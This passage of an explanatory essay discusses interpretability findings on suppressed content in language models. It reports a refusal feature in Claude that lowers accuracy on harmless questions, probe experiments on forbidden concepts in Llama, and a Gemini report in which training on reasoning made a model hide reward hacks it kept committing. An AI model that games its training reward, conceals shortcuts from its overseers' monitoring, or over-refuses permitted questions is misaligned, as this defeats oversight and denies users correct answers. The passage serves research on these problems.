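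The model still seemed to represent which answer was right. A feature for correct answers was more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases. Helpfulness and avoiding harm favour different replies here, and the losing answer remained in the model.

Claude has attention heads that normally attend to the right answer and carry its letter forward. The researchers found that these heads no longer reliably attended to the right answer. A feature that is active when Claude refuses a request and offers an alternative was lowering the heads' attention to text that seemed harmful. The researchers had first considered another explanation, that the heads still picked the right answer and a later component reversed it.

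The researchers calculated how pairs of features affect an attention score and compared the results with 1,000 random pairs. Pairing the refusal feature with a feature for harm lowered the score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to the average pair. Pairing it with the feature for correct answers had almost no effect. The mechanism therefore seems to suppress attention to whatever looks harmful, whether or not it is correct.

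The researchers tested this by making the wrong answer look more harmful, which raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Making the right answer look less harmful did not reliably help, perhaps because many features and layers contribute to detecting harm. Pushing the model's activity away from the single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Making the same change to only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

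The experiment fits distributed competition better than a clean selector. Positive and negative influences acted on the same attention heads, and the attention to the two answers became similar. Accuracy was also close to guessing, at 48.1 per cent. A selector that reliably withheld the answer would have brought it close to zero. However, reliable withholding on some questions and none on others could also produce this result, so accuracy alone is weak evidence.

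A feature can have a strong effect without being a central selector. In the homework example, removing the push of −2 would change the outcome greatly, even though the pushes are simply added together. The refusal feature also worked by adding a negative influence to attention scores, and the researchers did not find that it compared helpfulness with avoiding harm.

Before assistant training, the model answered all 129 questions correctly, even with the harmful statements. Later training either created the refusal mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. Either way, it changed when the model used its knowledge but didn't remove that knowledge. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, and the features explain only part of the mechanism. A similar pattern appeared when users listed medical symptoms and when they asked for a fake invoice, so it may not be limited to multiple-choice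 questions.

### A word the model must not mention

Suppressed content also persists when the model has no apparent reason to express it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) takes its question from a psychology experiment in which people tried not to think about a white bear. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, for example, to describe an arctic environment, and added one of several instructions, such as "Include white bear in the description", "Do not mention white bear" or "Do not mention flowers". The full test covered 17 concepts and 136 contexts.

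They then trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present. A higher score means the concept is easier to recover. For each way of reading the activity, the table gives the scores from the layer with the largest difference between suppressing the concept directly and leaving it out of the prompt.

| Activity the probe reads | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
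|---|---|---|---|
| The words for the concept | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

These scores are high largely because the prompt names the concept. A model that has just processed the words "white bear" will contain information about white bears whether the concept is requested or forbidden. The prompt in the absent condition doesn't include those words, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of suppression from the effect of naming.

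The final word of the prompt is a better place to look, because the model starts its reply from there. In layer 3, the average score at that word was 0.39 when the concept was absent and 0.67 when the instruction forbade it. The difference shrank in later layers, while a requested concept stayed easy to recover. This is consistent with a process that represents the forbidden concept early and weakens that representation before the model writes, although a probe cannot show what causes the weakening.

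Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried instructions that described a concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". In Llama and two other models, the concept was still easier to recover than when the prompt left it out. Repetition of the name therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a description can also evoke a concept. Requested concepts were easiest to recover, followed by forbidden ones and then absent ones. The models therefore did not show the strongest form of the white bear effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more active than thinking about it on purpose.

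Redgrave and colleagues' requirement that losing options should not distort the winner suggests a more useful test, which is whether a suppressed concept still affects the reply. Instructions to avoid certain words kept those words out of the replies, but the replies were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than replies to prompts that left it out (a difference of 0.012 on a similarity scale). For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

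We would expect this leakage if the losing content still contributed a little to the output, but the mention of the concept in the prompt could also have caused it. The experiment in which Claude had to avoid naming France is better evidence that suppression uses an early representation of the word. Ramnauth and Scassellati's results are correlations and do not test this.

Suppressing a word does not by itself involve a conflict of values. A model that leaves out "white bear" is following an instruction, and neither experiment gives any sign that it has a competing aim to mention bears. The persistence of the suppressed content doesn't favour either picture, because losing competitors in the basal ganglia account can also stay active and keep sending their saliences to the selector.

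### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Training can also suppress what a model writes about a behaviour without suppressing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a run that put direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to earn a high training score without doing the task as intended.

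*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention hacks less often.

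Suppose one set of influences gives taking the shortcut a total push of 2, and another set gives mentioning it a total push of 2 (the numbers are invented). If training subtracts 3 from the push toward mentioning the shortcut, the probability of mentioning it falls from 88 to 27 per cent, while the probability of taking it stays at 88 per cent. If a single gate controlled both behaviours, closing it would reduce both probabilities.

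The run is therefore weak evidence against a single gate controlling both taking shortcuts and mentioning them. Google's figures measure only behaviour, so they do not show whether the model had competing values, whether their influences added together, or whether a selector chose between them. A selector could also treat taking a shortcut and writing about it as separate actions, in which case training could have closed the gate for only one of them.
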